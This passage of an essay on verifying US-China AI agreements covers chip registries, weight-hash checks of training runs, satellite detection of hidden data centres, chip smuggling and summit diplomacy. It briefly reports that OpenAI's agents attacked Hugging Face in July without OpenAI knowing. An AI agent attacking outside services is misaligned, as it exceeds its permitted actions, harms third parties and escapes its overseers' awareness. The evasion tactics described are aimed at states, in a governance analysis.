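These bodies publish little about classified AI, so outsiders can't tell how often they examine it or how well. The public inventory of federal AI systems leaves out the intelligence agencies and national security systems. Some secrecy is justified, since an enemy could learn from a detailed report how to exploit a targeting system's errors. But an auditor could publish how many systems she had examined, what access she had and whether the agency had fixed the faults, without describing the faults.

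Auditors can also examine an intelligence agency's secret work without relying mainly on the agency for evidence. In the Netherlands, staff of a separate review committee, the CTIVD, can search the intelligence services' computer systems directly. An auditor with this kind of access to a military AI system could sample its recommendations herself and check how often the officers who approved them had looked at the evidence. To test the model as well, she might need help from the company that built it. American government contracts usually give the Government Accountability Office access to a supplier's records about the contract, but that does not clearly include the model.

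## Proposals to verify a state's AI development by its computing hardware

A government's secret AI work will be even harder for a rival government to see than for its own auditors. The United States and China have no legal power over each other's laboratories, and neither would simply hand over its models. Most proposals for checking compliance with an agreement between them therefore start with the chips that AI runs on.

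Inspectors can track AI chips for some of the same reasons they can track plutonium. Chips can be counted, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them. An H100 has cost about $30,000, and 10,000 of them draw about 10 megawatts continuously. Very few companies can make such chips. As Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. A model's code and weights are much harder to control because anyone who has them can copy them.

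However, inspectors learn less from a chip than from a sample of uranium, in which a single particle can contradict a state's declaration. A chip looks the same whatever its owner has used it for. Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a beneficial model takes the same hardware as training a criminal one, and only the code and data differ. Inspectors would have to find the chips and also determine what they had been used for.

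### From one promise to four checks

The simplest promise two states could make is not to train any model with more than a set number of operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists others, such as testing every frontier model for dangers before wide release, or halting work on a model whose risks nobody can manage. It argues that much of the checking would be the same for all of these. Inspectors have to establish which models, data and code the state ran on large numbers of chips, and can then test whether those obeyed the rule. The paper does not settle whether a limit on operations would make anyone safer.

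They adapt a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency to divide the work into four checks. For a limit on training runs, inspectors would need to confirm that:

- the state carried out its declared runs as it described them;
- those runs stayed within the limit;
- its known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- it has no hidden data centres.

The first two checks concern correctness and the last two concern completeness. A state that wanted to cheat would target the weakest of the four, so the whole system is only about as strong as that check.

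| Method | What it can show | What the inspectors must trust | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Production records and spot checks | Not yet; older chips are the hardest part |
| Satellites and power data | That a large data centre exists | That nobody has disguised it | Yes, for large sites |
| Inspections | How many chips are in a building, and whether anyone has tampered with them | That the state admits them everywhere that matters | Nuclear inspections offer a model |
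| Repeating part of a training run | That a declared run produced a declared model | The computer that repeats it | Needs research |
| Records kept by the chips | What each chip ran | The chip's designer, manufacturer and defences | Early versions exist, but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declaration | The taps, and access to unencrypted data | Needs development |
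| Power sensors on chips | Whether the chips did much more work than declared | The sensors and the estimates based on them | Needs development |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | That somebody will talk, and truthfully | Yes |

### Checking a declared training run

In the first step of Shavit's scheme, software built into the chip would pause the work at random moments and copy whatever part of the model's weights was in memory. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would record a hash, a short string computed from the copy. The hash does not reveal the weights, but if the owner later shows the inspectors different weights, their hash will not match the recorded one.

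The owner must also keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the owner has to produce the transcript of the run it came from. The inspectors then repeat parts of the training to see whether they get the same weights.

Repeating a small part can be enough. Suppose the inspectors divide a run into 10,000 segments and repeat 30 at random, which takes 0.3% of the original computing. If a tenth of the segments are false, the chance of picking at least one is

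1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If the state slips forbidden data into only ten of the segments, inspectors have about a 3% chance of checking one of them. They must also recognise that the segment is false. Training rarely gives identical results when repeated, so inspectors have to allow small differences, and a state can try to keep the effects of its cheating within that margin.

The inspectors would not need to examine every chip either. A state with a million chips might use 289,000 of them for a 100-day run at twice the permitted size. Only copies made after the run passed the limit are incriminating, but if each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, almost all of the 289,000 will hold at least one incriminating copy. An inspector who examines seven of the state's chips at random has a 91% chance of catching the violation. If the run used only 8,000 chips, she would have to examine about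 290 for roughly the same chance.

Shavit estimated that catching any training run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 in 2021.

These proposals depend on the chip keeping accurate records. Shavit concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's defences, but he expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could see. Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired, and replacing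 four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Chinese inspectors might also suspect that a chip designed by Nvidia hides something, and American inspectors might suspect the same of one from Huawei. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) add in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

One way around this is to leave the AI chips unmodified and attach separate devices that both sides have examined, which can be much simpler than an AI chip and so easier to check. Some would record hashes of the data that passes between chips. The owner would later supply the data itself to a neutral data centre that both states had built and guarded together, where computers would check it against the hashes and test whether the work had obeyed the rules. The inspectors would learn only the result. Other devices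 would measure the chips' power use to see whether they had done more computation than the declared runs required. This adapts the compute accounting proposed for company audits to a case in which the inspectors cannot trust the owner's logs.

Harack and colleagues think states could design, build and install some of these devices with as little as several months of focused work, and could verify rules on data centres within a few years. Baker and colleagues describe more obstacles. To monitor all the traffic between chips, engineers would have to redesign proprietary equipment that manufacturers sometimes package together with the chip. Precise checks might also require one device per chip, and therefore millions of devices. Both accounts could be right if the early devices are cruder and monitor less traffic. Miles Brundage, who led the 2026 proposal for company audits, contributed to both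 reports.

The conference paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to log the data entering and leaving a group of chips when neither side trusts the other's processors. The logs would provide raw evidence for checks on known data centres, but the paper explicitly leaves out the problem of hidden ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys the field and judges it "technically feasible in principle but unevenly mature in practice".

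### Finding a hidden data centre

Satellites can look for hidden data centres without anyone's permission. The best clue is the cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 H100s might cover only 2,000 square metres, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that rows of cooling towers would look odd beside a building that small. A building for 1,000 chips needs only the kind of cooler found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

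Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres can be reliably detected above about 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. This rests on a single study, in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners of those data centres were not trying to hide them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

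*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes some ways a state could hide a data centre. The state could put it underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power station, where its electricity use would be less conspicuous. Inspectors could also look for unexplained imports and payments, but a state might make its own chips or buy them through shell companies.

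It is harder to hide a data centre from the people who work there. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If 300 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 30 people, it is 26%. But their decisions would not be independent, because a government that frightens one employee into silence probably frightens the others too. Baker and colleagues also expect that projects will need fewer people as AI does more of the work.

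Inspectors could make employees more likely to report violations by meeting them regularly in person, so that nobody has to make contact secretly, and by paying for information. In 2018, an American government programme awarded $83 million to three whistleblowers who had exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. Rival states can see such rewards as recruitment for espionage, and Iran objected on these grounds to the American reward for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

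### When the same model needs fewer chips

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^27 operations, the limit in two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A state decides to carry out such a run in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its chips can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and achieve 40% of that in practice. The state needs

10^27 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 289,000 chips

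They would draw about 290 megawatts, and a site that large would be very difficult to hide.

Better training methods steadily reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Nobody knows how fast this will continue, so the table uses two assumed rates of improvement, 3-fold and 6-fold per year.

| To train an equally capable model | Today | In two years, at 3-fold a year | In two years, at 6-fold a year |
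|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Chips needed for 100 days | 289,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Power | 290 MW | 32 MW | 8 MW |
| Time needed with 10,000 hidden chips | 7.9 years | 321 days | 80 days |

The site's power use drops below 10 megawatts, the limit of reliable satellite detection, in just under two years at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one. Faster chips would shorten both times, since the state would need fewer of them.

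A fixed threshold fails even if nobody hides anything, because after two years at the slower rate, a state could use a ninth of the permitted operations to train the model that the agreement was meant to prevent. The parties could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would then have to monitor many more laboratories and look for much smaller sites. The strictest proposal in the comparison, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and colleagues, would ban runs above 10^24 operations. On the assumptions above, a run of that size needs only 289 chips for 100 days.

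If the parties want to prevent a particular capability forever, chip inspections will eventually fail. Baker and colleagues have a more modest aim, to monitor the most advanced work so that governments understand new dangers and can prepare defences before the capability spreads. A hidden site with 8,000 chips could use improved methods to reproduce a model from two years earlier, but it would struggle to overtake laboratories using the same methods on 289,000 chips. If states needed longer to prepare, they could limit chip production or some kinds of AI research, though both would be costly.

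### Megaspeed and the missing chips

The search would be easier if inspectors knew where every chip had gone. A registry would record each chip's location from the factory until its destruction, and inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to confirm the recorded locations.

The first difficulty is accounting for the chips already in use. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and researchers can trace 15.7 million of them to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify most of the rest but still leave around a million unaccounted for. If those chips are as fast as the ones in the example, they are enough for three simultaneous runs of 10^27 operations. Their owners may be doing nothing wrong. The chips could also be spread over many small sites, and Harack and colleagues assume, to be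 cautious, that developers will learn to train one model across such sites with little loss of efficiency.

The second difficulty is that chips can be moved between countries. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major customer of Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped supply China with advanced chips that American law restricts. According to Lau and colleagues, US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

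If a company had smuggled out 1% of its chips, 299 random spot checks would very probably reveal that at least one was missing. The company might say it had scrapped the chip, so the registry would also have to record the destruction of chips.

Until November, however, a loophole let Chinese companies use restricted chips without moving them, by renting them in data centres abroad. The registry would have shown each chip in its expected location. To find out who was using it and for what, inspectors would have needed the owner's customer records or one of the monitoring methods described earlier. The Commerce Department addressed the loophole in an interim rule on 16 November. Nvidia has also begun to require some foreign cloud companies to verify the location of its chips. This is a first step towards a registry, although Nvidia profits from selling more chips.

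The Megaspeed investigation also suggests that a registry would depend heavily on the people following up its warnings. The Commerce Department already had suspicions, and about a year passed between the transfer of the case and the listing.

Export controls create a reason to smuggle chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how a country used its chips, exporters might not need to ban sales to the whole country. Under such an arrangement, China would get chips and the United States would learn where they were. Recent chip sales offered an opportunity to try something like this. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had yet shipped, and Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200, the model at the centre of the policy.

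### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's summary of the outcome mentions both and says the next discussions are planned for November.

In a speech that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That could eventually help them agree on what a verified test should look like. But neither his reported remarks nor the reported summit outcome includes inspections, chip counts or any other way for one country to check the other's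 claims.

The White House announcement of the US-China warning channel did not specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. But a company can only report an incident it knows about, and in July OpenAI did not know that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face until after Hugging Face had shut them out.

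Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so any limit on development looks like an attempt to stop it. When American officials raised the dangers of AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed them as theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that China naturally sees American proposals for limits as "a trap".

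### Would states let the inspectors in?

People who work on verification tend to be more hopeful. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post on the Substack newsletter amodo, similarly argues that the two countries could slow down together without having to trust each other. On this view, the tools are needed because each government might accept a limit if it could see that the other was keeping to it, and at present neither can.

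Enemies have accepted very intrusive checks before. Shavit points out that Russia let American inspectors examine randomly chosen missiles because it wanted to be sure the United States was keeping to the same limits. Baker and colleagues add that a frightening event can change what governments will accept, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. This may already be starting to happen with AI. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had alarmed both the American and Chinese governments, and officials were quietly discussing an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times. Even then, Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, told the newspaper that American policymakers showed almost no support for formal talks with China on governing AI. In September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue.

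Inspecting an AI data centre could expose more secrets than inspecting a missile silo. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but anyone who gets hold of a model's weights has the model. The same chips may also work for an intelligence agency and a drug company on the same day. Harack and colleagues try to solve this with a neutral data centre, but both states would have to believe that it was secure against the other's best hackers. They expect verification to remain extremely difficult for weapons that carry their own AI, even after five years of serious effort.

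A list of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But those two countries could deter each other, as the United States and China can. Iran could not deter the United States and Israel, whose aircraft bombed nuclear sites that inspectors knew well. Smaller countries with large data centres may therefore be reluctant to disclose where they are.

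Some proposals go beyond monitoring. Chips could be designed to run only with a licence confirming that their owner was following the rules. This would address hidden data centres, since stolen or undeclared chips would soon stop working. But whoever issued the licences could also switch off another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. That would reassure a state only if it had a veto, which it could then use to block a shutdown over its own violations.

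Koopmanschap and Barten, who studied only the technical side, accept that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before the technical limits do. Timing is also a problem, because states may not agree to inspections until something frightens them, but engineers need years to make inspections reliable. Meanwhile, the stock of chips that nobody tracked from the factory grows each year.
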